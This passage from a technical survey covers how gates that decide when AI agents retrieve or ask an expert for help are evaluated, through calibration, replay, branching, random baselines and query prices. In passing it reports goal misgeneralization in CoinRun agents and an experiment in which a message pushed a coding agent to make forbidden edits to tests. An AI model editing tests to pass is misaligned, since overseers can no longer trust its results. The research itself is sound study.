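| Depth | Mistral | GPT-OSS | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.2 → 2.5 | 27.7 → 2.5 | 25.5 → 2.0 |
| 1 | 27.4 → 18.1 | 12.2 → 9.5 | 22.0 → 5.5 |
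| 2 | 27.3 → 16.7 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
| 3 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 → 8.0 | 12.8 → 14.6 |

At depth 3 the map increased the error for all three models. The models were badly overconfident when they had no passages to read, so the fitted map lowered high confidence. After three slices the models had usually read what they needed, and their high confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. Mistral stated a confidence of 0.9 or more in 2,293 of its 2,457 depth-3 states. Its average confidence was 0.93 and 79% of its answers were right, but the map lowered the average to 0.56.

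The rule was meant to accept answers with a 70% chance of being correct, but it rejected many answers from a group that was correct 79% of the time. On HotpotQA alone, 83% of Mistral's depth-3 answers were correct, yet the calibrated gate left 44% of questions unanswered.

The same problem affects thresholds chosen for their rate. A threshold that makes the agent commit on half of all questions at depth 0 will produce a different share at depth 3, because the stated confidences have changed. Fitting a new map to all the depth-3 answers would only partly solve this. A gated agent reaches depth 3 only on questions where its confidence stayed low at depths 0, 1 and 2, and confidence may mean something different on those questions than on the full set. The threshold also determines which questions those are.

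With stored states, one can replay the complete gate on a separate set of questions, adjust the threshold until the mean number of retrievals reaches the target, and only then replay the gate on the test questions. Using two thresholds, one for committing early and one for the final decision to decline, would make it possible to match coverage too.

When an agent decides only once per question whether to retrieve, ranking the scores on separate data is enough to set the threshold, as with the image classifiers. The same threshold can produce very different retrieval rates with different models. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, an entropy threshold of 0.80 led to retrieval on 2.8% of TriviaQA questions with Qwen2.5-7B and on 52.4% with Llama-3.1-8B.

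The main comparisons do not match retrieval rates across scores, and here the usual bias is reversed. With Llama on TriviaQA, accuracy was 80.8% without retrieval and 67.6% with retrieval on every question, so a gate that retrieves less looks better even if it chooses at random. The entropy gate reached 74.4% while retrieving on 52.4% of questions. Random retrieval at that rate would give about 73.9%. The token-gap gate reached 83.8%, but it retrieved on only 0.1% of questions.

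That last figure has a further problem. Retrieving on 0.1% of questions can raise accuracy by about 0.1 points at most, but the reported gain over never retrieving is 3.0 points. Some other difference between the runs must explain nearly all of that gain. Replay rules out this kind of error because it uses the stored baseline answer whenever a gate does not retrieve. If the gate makes a single decision, replay requires only two stored answers per question, one with documents and one without. Wang and colleagues make that paired comparison in an appendix to see where retrieval helps or hurts.

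### What the stored path leaves out

A live agent writes its own search queries, and searching at a different moment may lead to a different query and different passages. Chhikara's plan fixes all of this in advance. It also draws on passages that the dataset has already marked as supporting the answer, which makes retrieval look more reliable than it usually is. Every model's accuracy was at least 37 points higher with three slices than with none. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, which used a real search index over Wikipedia, retrieving on every question lowered accuracy for both models on all three question sets. A gate that retrieves often could therefore look good in Chhikara's setting and poor in Wang's.

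How the plan divides passages into slices also affects the value of each query. HotpotQA questions normally have two supporting passages, and the plan puts one in the first slice and the other in the third, so the second slice holds only distractors. Mistral's accuracy is therefore almost the same at depths 1 and 2 (66.6% and 66.4%) and rises to 83.0% at depth 3. Chhikara finds that, averaged over models and datasets, one more slice corrects a wrong answer in 17.7% of cases and makes a right one wrong in 3.6%, and concludes that a gate needs a separate estimate of whether the next retrieval will help. On HotpotQA, even a perfect estimate of the next slice's effect would usually favor stopping at depth 1. The estimate would have to cover more than the next slice, because the next two retrievals together add 11 to 16 points.

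The gate labels some questions for escalation, but nobody answers them, and the study counts them as failures with no cost. If an expert answered every question that the agent declined, and was right on a share *e* of them, overall accuracy in percent for Mistral on MuSiQue would be 15.9 + 0.3*e* with the raw gate and 3.3 + 92.7*e* with the calibrated one. The calibrated gate would be more accurate overall if the expert was right on at least 14% of the declined questions, but it would call the expert 561 times, compared with twice for the raw gate. A fair comparison of complete systems would need to match the number of escalations as well as retrievals.

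### A replay stream from one contestant's run

Chhikara collected the states before either gate ran, so they favor neither. In other studies, the stored states come from a run of the gate being tested. In *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a small student model carries out a series of tasks on websites. When it fails, a gate decides whether to ask a stronger teacher model for a demonstration. If the demonstration succeeds, the student trains on it before the next task.

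The student is already known to be wrong, so the gate estimates only whether the teacher will succeed. It finds the ten most similar earlier failures on which it queried the teacher and calculates the share that the teacher solved, giving closer matches more weight. It queries the teacher if this share is at least 0.30 or if there is too little similar experience for an estimate.

The gate's choices were tested by replaying the decisions on the 111 failures from one completed run, 40 of which the teacher could solve. The gate made 85 queries, of which 35 were useful. Random choices, also of 85 failures, averaged 31.1 useful queries and would reach 35 or more only about 3% of the time. At four nearby settings, the gate's lead ranged from 2.5 to 5.9 useful queries, but these settings share most of their queries and so add little independent evidence.

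The gate influenced the 111 failures because its queries determined which demonstrations the student learned from. A random gate running from the start would have trained a different student with different failures. This bias could hurt or help the gate in the comparison. For example, if its demonstrations taught the student to handle search forms, search failures would become rarer later in the stream, which would hurt the gate if its estimates were most accurate on those failures. Or the gate may have left a stream full of tasks similar to those already in its memory, which would help it.

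The replay therefore supports only the claim that, on these failures, the gate finds teachable cases somewhat more often than chance. It does not show that the student learns more. In the live runs on the same benchmark, the student completed an average of 39.5 of 150 tasks with the gate, using 82 teacher calls, and 41 with a query after every failure, using 105. The live comparison included no random gate with about 82 calls. Even without running one, Zhang, Cao and colleagues could have replayed the gate and a random gate over failures from several runs, including one with random queries. If the gate led on the failures from every run, its lead would be hard to attribute to which run produced them.

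### Branching from saved states

A stored path shows only what followed the action the agent took. One can find out what another action would have led to by saving the complete state of the environment, returning to it and acting differently. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this with an agent that can search, read a passage, verify a claim or give its final answer. From a saved state, they run both the action the agent chose and an alternative drawn from the legal actions, and the same frozen model finishes both branches. A branch scores 1 if the answer and the list of supporting evidence are both correct, and 0 otherwise. The difference *D* between the two scores is a sample of how much the choice mattered. If one branch retrieves and the other answers at once, the average of *D* is the value of that query in that state.

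Meng and colleagues use these differences to train agents, but the method could also be used to compare gates. One would run an agent, find the states where gates A and B disagree, and branch at each of them. This would measure the value of a query only where the gates differ. Unlike replay along a fixed path, it would also let the agent write new searches and receive new passages in each branch.

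If the saved states come only from runs with gate A, the comparison has the same weakness as the web-agent study, so it should also include states from runs with gate B. Each branch changes a single decision and leaves the rest to the frozen model, so the result is the effect of one query. Adding up these effects does not give the effect of using B throughout, because B would make its own decisions after the branch.

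A single difference is noisy, since *D* can only be −1, 0 or 1. Meng and colleagues ran 4,096 pairs at each of 64 HotpotQA states and got a typical standard error of 0.007, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.44 for one pair. Measuring the value of a query in one particular state to within 0.1 would take around 80 pairs. An average over many disagreements needs far fewer pairs per state.

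They also reduce the cost by branching at only some states. A model first predicts the difference *d* for every decision, and each decision then has a known probability *q* of an actual branch. The estimate is

*d* + (*S*/*q*) × (*D* − *d*),

where *S* is 1 if the branch runs and 0 if not. With a prediction of 0.1 and a one-in-four chance of a branch, the estimate is 0.1 when no branch runs and 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.7 when one runs and gives a difference of 1. Individual estimates can be wild, but their average is correct even if the predictions are poor, provided that the predictions are fixed beforehand and the recorded probabilities are the ones used. Even with this saving, training took about twice the computation of ordinary training on the same number of original episodes.

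The comparison depends on restoring the state exactly. Meng and colleagues prove that if imperfect restoration shifts the probabilities of what follows by at most δ in each branch, the measured difference is off by at most 2δ. They checked 20,480 restorations on HotpotQA and 19,456 on MuSiQue and found no mismatch in the fields they examined. However, their tools were local programs searching a fixed set of passages. They warn that live services and irreversible actions would need isolation or a faithful emulator.

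## A game-playing agent that asks for help

Replay worked for the retrieval agents because each gate only chose where to stop along a recorded path. In a video game, each action the expert supplies can move the character somewhere it would not have gone. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared seven gates in this setting at equal query rates. A query here is a request for the expert's next action, and the query rate is the share of time steps on which the agent makes one. A gate that queried at random did about as well as the best of the seven.

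### An agent that runs past the coin

The agent plays CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin, the only source of reward. In the original version, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

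Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the wall. They had learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training. Such an agent still collects coins that happen to lie in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected moved coins only 3.63 percentage points more often than an agent that ignored coins.

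Trinh and colleagues used the same algorithm to train a *weak agent* on the original levels and an *expert* on levels with moved coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever the gate triggered a query, the expert's action replaced the agent's for that one step. A run earned 10 points if the character reached the coin and 0 otherwise.

### Seven scores on one axis

Five of the gates use the agent's own output. At each step, the agent's network gives every action a number called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities, and draws an action at random from those probabilities. Four of the gates each query when one value is too low: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the action drawn, or the logit of the action drawn. The fifth queries when the entropy of the probabilities is too high.

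The gates based on the drawn action are partly random. Suppose the agent gives "right" a probability of 0.9 and "jump" 0.1, and the threshold is 0.2. The gate then queries only when the agent draws "jump", which happens on one in ten visits to the same state.

The other two gates use Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector. It trains a network to map observations from the training levels into as small a sphere as possible, then scores each new observation by its distance from the center. One gate applies it to the raw image and the other to the agent's internal representation of the image, taken from the layer before the output.

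To set thresholds, Trinh and colleagues ran the weak agent on the original levels and recorded its scores. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability triggers a query on 20% of the steps in those levels. They then measured the actual query rate on the moved-coin levels and plotted average reward against it. Every gate's curve runs from the weak agent's reward at a 0% query rate to the expert's reward at 100%.

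For the five action-based gates, the realised query rates on the moved-coin levels were very close to the percentiles. This makes the gates easy to compare, but it is also a warning sign that the moved coin may not have made the agent much less certain. If it had, a threshold that triggered on 20% of training steps should have triggered more often in the test. This evidence is only suggestive, because the queries also changed which states the agent met.

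### The random gate

All five action-based gates improved on the agent's unaided reward, with no significant differences among them. The anomaly detector given raw images did slightly better, and the one given the agent's internal representation did better still. But a gate that queried with a fixed probability at every step clearly beat the action-based gates and roughly matched the best anomaly detector. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested more environments and again found random querying hard to beat.

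Trinh and colleagues examined the runs to find out why. With the action-based gates, the agent queried most often at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came upon the coin. They suspect the random gate did better because it queried more at the beginning and middle of the level, when the expert could still guide the character to the coin. The best anomaly detector also queried throughout the level, but its queries showed no relation to the coin's appearance. It may have beaten the action-based gates only because it spread its queries out.

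A character that misses the coin may push against the wall until time runs out. It then spends most steps of a long failed level at the wall, so even a random gate would make most of its queries there. To show that a gate is more likely to query at the wall, one has to compare its query rate there with its rate elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues describe the pattern of queries at the wall but don't give those rates.

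### Twenty queries at the wall

Consider a level limited to 100 steps. The character passes the coin at step 30 and reaches the wall at step 80. One gate queries on every step from 81 to 100, and another queries at random on 20% of steps. If the level runs its full length, both have a query rate of 20%.

| Steps | Part of the level | Queries by the wall gate | Queries by the random gate (average) |
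|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Up to the coin | 0 | 6 |
| 31–80 | From the coin to the wall | 0 | 10 |
| 81–100 | At the wall | 20 | 4 |

The random gate has a 0.8³⁰ chance, or about one in 800, of making no query up to the coin, and the wall gate never makes one.

The losing gate may even be better at detecting errors. Suppose the agent chooses wrong actions on steps 28 to 30, when it jumps over the coin, and on all 20 steps at the wall. The wall gate queries on 20 of these 23 errors and on no correct action, while the random gate queries on fewer than five of the errors on average. But only the three errors at the coin affect the result. If a single expert action on steps 28 to 30 is enough to collect the coin, the random gate succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The wall gate misses all three errors and never succeeds, because its 20 expert actions cannot bring the character back to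 the coin, which is 50 steps away.

In CoinRun, late queries are probably even less useful because the expert supplies only one action per query. The expert may move the character one step left, but if the gate does not query again, the agent is likely to move it back to the right.

### The same help at different times

Trinh and colleagues did not test whether timing explained the random gate's success. An experiment with language-model agents provides more direct evidence that timing matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the run, measured relative to the average length of runs with complete instructions. The agent could not ask for the information, so every run received it exactly once and only the timing varied.

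The table gives their results on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, as the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

| When the information arrives | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
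| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal added 38 points when supplied after a tenth of the run, 10 points after three tenths, and nothing after seven tenths. Each kind of information was tested on only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model. The missing-goal figures of 0.39 and 0.40 are practically equal, so they do not support the abstract's claim that delaying any kind of information past the middle of the run is worse than never supplying it. On code-repair tasks, agents told about a missing constraint after 90% of the run still did better than agents never told (0.68 against 0.56). The loss from delay therefore depends on how much the agent can still undo.

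The loop-triggered system from the opening section also depends on errors being reversible, because it calls the language model only after the fast model starts repeating itself. In the navigation game, a wrong turn only wastes time, but in the cooking game, the fast model can ruin an ingredient with a single action. Yu and colleagues found that one language model won all 100 cooking games when it made every decision, but only 83 when the system called it after repetition. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by the fast model.

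### Each gate is judged on states it helped create

In an image test, every estimator scores the same pictures, but in CoinRun, the situations an estimator scores depend on when its gate queries. Querying early may lead the character to the coin, which ends the level before the agent reaches the wall, while an agent whose gate queries late often reaches the wall. Measuring how well each estimator detects errors in its own runs would therefore test the estimators on different situations.

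The same estimator can get very different AUROCs when different gates control the queries, because the gates can produce different sets of states. Suppose the wall gate's score is high on steps 81 to 100 and has the same low value everywhere else. Over the full 100 steps, its AUROC for the agent's 23 errors is 0.93. In a run where an expert action leads the character to the coin at step 30, the same score is low throughout, and its AUROC for the three errors is 0.50.

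Good estimates of success don't remove this problem. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) points out that a model of an agent's chance of success does not capture how asking for help changes the states that follow. A state with a 40% chance of success may be a poor place to ask for help if the chance will still be 40% after the expert acts.

Getting help also affects how often the agent needs help later, so a stricter gate can lead to more queries. Yu and colleagues compared waiting for two earlier repetitions with waiting for three before calling the language model, using 20 tasks from each of three games. Waiting for the third raised total calls from 833 to 975. By contrast, a stricter threshold can never produce more queries on a fixed test set.

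Testing every gate on the same 1,000 levels makes the comparison fairer, but the runs can still reach different states. The weak agent draws its actions at random, and after the first difference in queries, two runs may use the random numbers differently. *Contextual Chain* (2026), a simulation study of network scheduling, addresses a similar problem by using a separate stream of random numbers for each source of chance. In CoinRun, one could separate the agent's draws from the gate's. This would reduce accidental differences between runs, but the states would still diverge because help changes the actions taken. Any significance test should treat levels, not steps, as the independent observations.

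### Equal percentages, unequal numbers of queries

The table above is based on both gates playing for 100 steps, but collecting the coin ends the level. In the example, the random gate succeeds at step 30 in 49% of runs and plays on to step 100 in the other 51%, so its average run lasts 66 steps. It queries on 20% of steps, so it makes about 13 queries per level, compared with 20 for the wall gate.

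If the comparison matched the number of queries per level instead, the random gate could query more often. If it queried at 55% of steps, it would succeed in 91% of runs and still average 20 queries per level.

| Gate | Query rate (share of steps) | Queries per level | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 20% | 20 | 0% |
| Random, matched per step | 20% | 13 | 49% |
| Random, matched per level | 55% | 20 | 91% |

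The bias can also go the other way, as it did in the navigation game, where random calls for help led to longer runs. The better unit depends on which resource is scarce. The share of steps is useful when a supervisor has to watch the whole run, because it measures how often the agent interrupts, but the number of queries per task matters more if each answer takes a minute of paid work.

Matching the number of queries is difficult because episode length depends on the query rate. Yu and colleagues first estimated the random policy's call probability on separate tasks. On the navigation game, a probability of 13.3% produced 577 calls, against 450 for their own system. Lowering it to 10.4% brought the total to 463. On the cooking game, two adjustments lowered the probability from 21.4% to 12.4% and the number of calls from 640 to 421, against a target of 420. They adjusted the probability using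 only the number of calls, not the success rate, but the later rounds used the test tasks, so they are not fully independent tests.

Researchers also have to decide how to average the query rate. Suppose a gate makes 25 queries in a run of 50 steps and 95 in a run of 950. Its query rates are 50% and 10%, which average 30%, but it queried on only 12% of all steps. Averaging over runs gives a short success as much weight as a long failure, while pooling the steps lets long failures dominate. Trinh and colleagues define the query rate for a single run, so a reader also needs to know how they combined the 1,000 runs.

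### Does winning at a fixed rate show superiority?

Trinh and colleagues argue that a method is superior if it outperforms another at any fixed query rate. They also suggest comparing the areas under the curves of reward against query rate. If "superior" refers to the complete help policy, the argument holds for this agent and expert, these levels, and help that lasts one step. A supervisor who can help on only a fixed share of steps should choose the policy that reaches the coin more often.

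The same conclusion does not follow for the estimator. In the example, the wall gate had the better error detector but still lost. Changing the form of help could also reverse the result without changing any score. If the expert kept control until the coin was collected, one query at the wall could be enough, since CoinRun's 1,000 steps leave plenty of time to go back. Trinh and colleagues list longer periods of help as future work. When Yu and colleagues tested help on 60 tasks, there were 887 separate takeovers when each lasted one move and 412 when each could last up to two.

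The action-based scores may also be working as intended, by measuring uncertainty about how to pursue the goal the agent learned. An agent that has learned to move right has no reason to be uncertain when it jumps over a coin, since jumping suits that goal. At the wall, it can no longer move right, and its action probabilities may spread out. This uncertainty is still about how to move right, so it doesn't indicate that the goal is wrong.

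### Gates trained on the test levels

To see how much better a gate could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more, which they call *skylines*, on the moved-coin levels with the expert available. Each learned by reinforcement when to use the agent's action and when the expert's. One received the raw image and the other only the agent's internal representation. Both far outperformed every other gate, including the random one, and even the expert playing alone.

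A combination can beat the expert only if the agent's action is sometimes better, so always querying does not give the best possible performance in this game. The skylines also made few queries. The image-based skyline queried on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent, so its overall rate was at most 11.4%. The other queried on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it.

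The second skyline tended to query near ledges, where the expert could choose whether and how far to jump. Many coins in the test levels lay on ledges, so querying there worked without information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation does not capture the coin, and that gates built on it without further training will always be limited.

The skyline's behavior is indirect evidence for that conclusion, since a gate may ignore information it has. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the representation would be a more direct test. The missing coin may be the smaller of the two problems, because the representation contained enough information for the skyline to choose very useful queries, yet the anomaly detector used the same representation and did no better than random. The skyline learned from reward which states were worth a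 query, while the anomaly detector learned only which states were unusual.

The skylines therefore show that much better help policies exist in this game. However, they had access to the test levels, the expert and the reward during training, so they do not show how much an uncertainty estimator could improve. They are also not strict upper bounds, since more training or a different network might do better.

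### Scoring every estimator on one log

One way to isolate the estimators is to record a set of runs, score every step with each estimator, and compare the scores. If the game can restore saved states exactly, the branching method from the retrieval section could then measure the value of a query at each step.

As in the web-agent study, the result depends on which policy produced the log. Runs without help contain many steps at the wall and no states that follow an expert's action. If the agent queries on half of all steps, it will rarely miss the coin, and the log will contain few steps at the wall.

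Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, get more from a single log by assigning help at random. At each eligible step, they record what is known, toss a fair coin to decide whether the agent gets help, and let the run continue. Because chance decides which steps get help, comparing final outcomes after helped and unhelped steps gives the average effect of help at that kind of step. If 140 of 200 helped steps end in success and 120 of 200 unhelped ones do, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Their estimator adds predicted outcomes to reduce noise, and their confidence intervals account for dependence between steps in the same run.

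The same log could be used to compare two gates, because the kinds of steps can overlap. One would estimate the effect of help on the steps each gate selects, using the same number of steps for both. Coin tosses would have decided when the agent got help earlier in the game, so neither gate would have influenced which states the agent reached.

This estimates the effect of one query when later help remains random. The effect may differ under a gate's own policy. For example, a query just before the coin helps less if the gate would have queried again on the next step. Evaluating a complete policy directly requires runs in which the coin tosses happen to match all its decisions. With 20 decisions per run, only about one run in a million matches any given policy, and runs in CoinRun can contain hundreds of decisions.

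Sawarni and colleagues do not need full matches because they model how the effect of help depends on the history of the run. They tested this on customer-service tasks in which a stronger model reviewed some of the agent's proposed actions. They estimated the gains from nine review policies using one log of 2,280 runs, then also ran each policy 456 times. For eight of the nine, the estimate from running the policy fell within the model's 95% interval. This result is encouraging, but the intervals are valid only if the model has the right form, and choosing which tool calls to review is simpler than choosing among hundreds of moves in a game.

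The log can also show how effects change during a run. In a coding experiment, the intervention, a message encouraging the agent to make forbidden edits to the tests, raised the violation rate by 3.3 points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth, although the confidence intervals overlap.

### Reporting when the queries happen

Researchers can also report the timing of queries without collecting a new log. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) plots how much advice a learning agent takes in each period of 100 steps, and the running total. For CoinRun, the natural phases are before the coin, between the coin and the wall, and at the wall. In the worked example, both gates have an overall query rate of 20%, but the wall gate's rates in these phases are 0%, 0% and 100%, while the random gate's rate is 20% in each.

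Phases defined by events are more informative than fixed blocks of time because the coin appears at a different step in each level. But defining them requires knowing which events matter, and Trinh and colleagues learned that the wall was important only by studying the failures.

The time to the first query is simpler to report. It averages five steps for a random gate with a rate of 20%, if the level lasts long enough, and is 81 steps for the wall gate. Runs without a query need separate treatment. When Gulati and colleagues let agents ask for missing information themselves, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Averaging over only the sessions with a question leaves out those in which the agent should have asked but did not. In CoinRun, a level may also end in success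 before the first query. The share of runs with a query by step 10, 20 or 30 avoids some of these problems if runs that have already ended are counted separately.

But early queries are not always better. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes *early advising*, which gives all the available advice in the first states an agent meets. In the worked example, 20 queries on steps 1 to 20 would come too early to affect the mistakes on steps 28 to 30. Early advising is still a useful baseline because it depends on timing alone. An estimator that cannot beat it may add nothing beyond a tendency to query early.

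### Random baselines matched by phase

A random gate can also match the timing of the gate under test. Suppose the gate under test queries on 2 of the 30 steps before the coin, 3 of the 50 between the coin and the wall, and 15 of the 20 at the wall. A *phase-matched random baseline* queries at random at the same rate in each phase. Comparing the two shows whether the gate under test selects better steps within a phase than chance would.

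The baseline queries at a rate of 2/30 before the coin, so it has a 19% chance of querying on at least one of steps 28 to 30. If the tested gate succeeds in 30% of levels, it has placed its few early queries better than chance, but it still does worse than the ordinary random gate, which succeeds in 49%. Both comparisons are needed to show that the estimator is useful before the coin and that the gate makes too many of its queries at the wall.

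Matching query rates by phase hides the benefit of choosing the right phase, which may be a gate's main strength. It also cannot test a gate that queries on every step of a phase, such as the wall gate, because the phase-matched random baseline would query on the same steps.

A phase-matched baseline also breaks up runs of consecutive queries, which matters if the expert needs several steps in a row to turn the character around. An alternative baseline applies the tested gate's pattern of query times to a different level. *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device* uses related controls. It compares its forecasts with a random predictor that spends the same amount of time in warning, and it shuffles the seizure times while preserving their number and the distribution of the gaps between them. In CoinRun, however, the original schedule may be longer than the new level, or may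 place its queries at a different distance from the coin.

The closed-loop problem also affects both controls. If the agent reaches the coin more often with a random gate, it spends fewer steps at the wall, so equal query rates within each phase still produce different query totals. Adjusting the rates until the totals agree would take repeated trial runs and undo the match in rates.

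## Fixing a price or a success target instead of the rate

Matching query rates in a closed loop takes repeated trial runs, and which method does best can depend on whether the rate is measured per step or per task. Some researchers therefore compare gates without matching rates. One approach is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each query and compare what remains. Another is to set a success rate that every method must reach and compare how much help each one needs.

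These rules can rank the same gates differently. The table shows an example with two new gates, again called A and B. The query rate is the share of tasks on which a robot asks for help. The last two columns give the success rate minus the price times the query rate. A price of 0.2 means that a query counts a fifth as much as a failed task.

| Gate | Query rate (share of tasks) | Success | Score at price 0.2 | Score at price 0.6 |
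|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| A | 40% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| B | 20% | 82% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| B | 40% | 88% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

At a query rate of 20%, B succeeds on 82% of tasks and A on 80%. To succeed on 88% of tasks, B has to query on 40% of them, but A needs to query on only 36% if its curve is a straight line between its two settings. At a price of 0.2, A at the 40% rate has the best score, 0.82. At a price of 0.6, B at the 20% rate has the best score, 0.70.

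The winner changes because the curves cross. If both are straight lines, they meet at a query rate of 30% and a success rate of 85%, and B is ahead at lower query rates and A at higher ones. If one gate had the higher curve at every rate, it would win under all three rules, as long as each gate used its best threshold.

### How a price selects a query rate

Let *S*(*b*) be the success rate at query rate *b*. With a price *p*, the best setting is the one that maximizes

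*S*(*b*) − *p* × *b*.

An additional query is worthwhile if it adds more than *p* successes. Going from the 20% to the 40% query rate raises A's success by 10 points, or 0.5 successes per additional query, while B gains 0.3 per additional query. A's best setting therefore changes from 40% to 20% when the price rises past 0.5, and B's changes when it rises past 0.3. At a price of 0.4, A at 40% and B at 20% both score 0.74, so A scores higher below that price and B scores higher above it.

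A price thus corresponds to a slope of the curve, and two gates given the same price will often query at different rates. No price makes 30% the uniquely best rate for either gate, because 30% lies on a straight stretch of each curve, where one of the ends is always at least as good as the middle. This especially affects the random baseline, whose curve on a fixed test set is a straight line, so its best rate at almost any price is 0% or 100%. A comparison that sets the random gate to its best rate for a given price would not show how random querying performs at the tested gate's rate.

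A price sweep can also skip part of a curve that gets steeper as the query rate rises. Suppose another gate succeeds on 70% of tasks without help, 72% at a query rate of 20%, and 90% at 40%. This could happen if the expert also fails on most of the tasks that the gate ranks as most uncertain. The 20% setting beats no help only if the price is below 0.1, and it beats the 40% setting only if the price is above 0.9. No price meets both conditions, so the 20% setting never appears in the sweep.

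Skipping the 20% setting does no harm if the user can mix settings. Using the 40% setting on a random half of the tasks and giving no help on the rest succeeds on 80% of tasks at an average query rate of 20%, which is much better than the 72% from the 20% setting. But a user who must use one threshold and can help on only 20% of tasks would get 72%, and would not learn this from the sweep.

### A price on each expert step

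YRC-Bench, the benchmark that Danesh and colleagues built, uses prices. Its name stands for "yield and request control", because the agent can hand control to an expert and take it back at any time step. The reward for one step is

reward = environment reward − α × *R* × *q*,

where *q* is 1 if the expert acts and 0 if the agent does. (The printed formula omits *q*, but the text implies it.) *R* is the expert's average reward per step, calculated by dividing its mean total reward on the test tasks by its mean episode length. With α = 1, an expert that plays the whole episode earns about zero after costs.

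For example, if the expert earns 10 points in an average of 50 steps, *R* is 0.2. At α = 0.5, each expert step deducts 0.1 points. An agent that earns 8 points with 20 expert steps keeps 6, while the expert playing alone keeps 5. The agent loses the same 2 points for those 20 steps whether the episode lasts 50 or 500 steps, so this price limits the number of queries per episode and not their share of the steps.

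Users can set α anywhere from 0 to 1. The tests use six evenly spaced values from 1/6 to 1, with 1,600 episodes at each. The summary measure is the area under the curve of mean reward against α. To estimate its uncertainty, Danesh and colleagues draw 256 episodes at random for each value of α, compute the area, and repeat this 1,000 times. They report the mean and standard deviation of the 1,000 areas. Because each draw uses only 256 of the 1,600 episodes, the standard deviation is more than twice as large as it would be for an average over all of them. The standard deviation also leaves out variation between training runs.

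Danesh and colleagues define the area for a single policy. If that policy keeps the same threshold at every price, it makes the same queries and only their price changes, so its mean reward falls linearly as α rises. The area then ranks policies exactly as their mean reward at a single price of 7/12, the midpoint of the range, would. Testing six prices adds information about a gate only if its threshold can change with the price.

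### Choosing a threshold without the expert

In YRC-Bench, the agent trains without the expert and without the test tasks, so the experimenter can't use either to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test with a weaker copy of the agent, trained half as much for the games and mazes and on 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot tasks. On the training tasks, this copy acts as the agent and the fully trained agent acts as the expert. They score every candidate policy in this simulation and test the best one.

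The candidates are thresholds at every tenth percentile of the values seen in training for each uncertainty score, and different query probabilities for the random gate. The simulation requires knowing how well the agent performs on the test tasks, so that the weaker copy can be made to perform about as poorly. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not achieve this match.

They trained and evaluated more than 2,600 policies from 23 methods in 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Three of the methods are fixed rules (always use the expert, never use it, or toss a coin at every step), and a fourth is the random gate with a tuned probability. Five use scores based on the agent's action output. The other 14 are seven versions of Deep SVDD, the anomaly detector from the CoinRun study, and seven versions of a policy trained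 by reinforcement learning. Each group of seven has one version for each combination of three kinds of input.

No method had the largest area in more than 3 of the 19 environments. As in CoinRun, random querying beat more elaborate methods in several environments. The methods tuned in the simulation won 14 environments, and the fixed rules won the other five. Counting wins puts similar methods at a disadvantage, because five closely related scores may split the wins in environments that suit them all. The action-based scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the CoinRun study.

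The random gate has an advantage in this kind of test because its query rate doesn't depend on the environment. A query probability of 0.3 gives a rate of about 30% anywhere, but a score threshold that gives 30% in the simulation might give 5% or 60% in the test. In a comparison at a fixed price, random querying could therefore beat a score that ranks states well but has a poorly chosen threshold. Matching the query rates would remove this drift.

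Danesh and colleagues have some evidence on how much this mattered. For the best method in each environment, they chose the policy again using the real expert and test tasks. The result improved little in most environments, and the main exceptions were CoinRun and a boss-fight game. However, they checked only the best methods, so the check would miss a method that lost because its threshold drifted.

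The seven reinforcement-learning policies served as oracles, like the skylines in the CoinRun study. Using one of them instead of the best ordinary method improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. On all five robot-arm tasks, even the weakest oracle beat the best other method. The gap was smallest on box packing, where they scored 0.83 and 0.73. On two of the mazes and a climbing game, by contrast, some simple methods came close to the oracle.

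Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple to make a good help policy. The oracle is more flexible than a threshold, but it could also learn from the real expert, and the comparison does not separate these two advantages. Training the same kind of policy as the oracle in the simulated conditions would separate them, and the benchmark's software already supports this.

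### A target success rate

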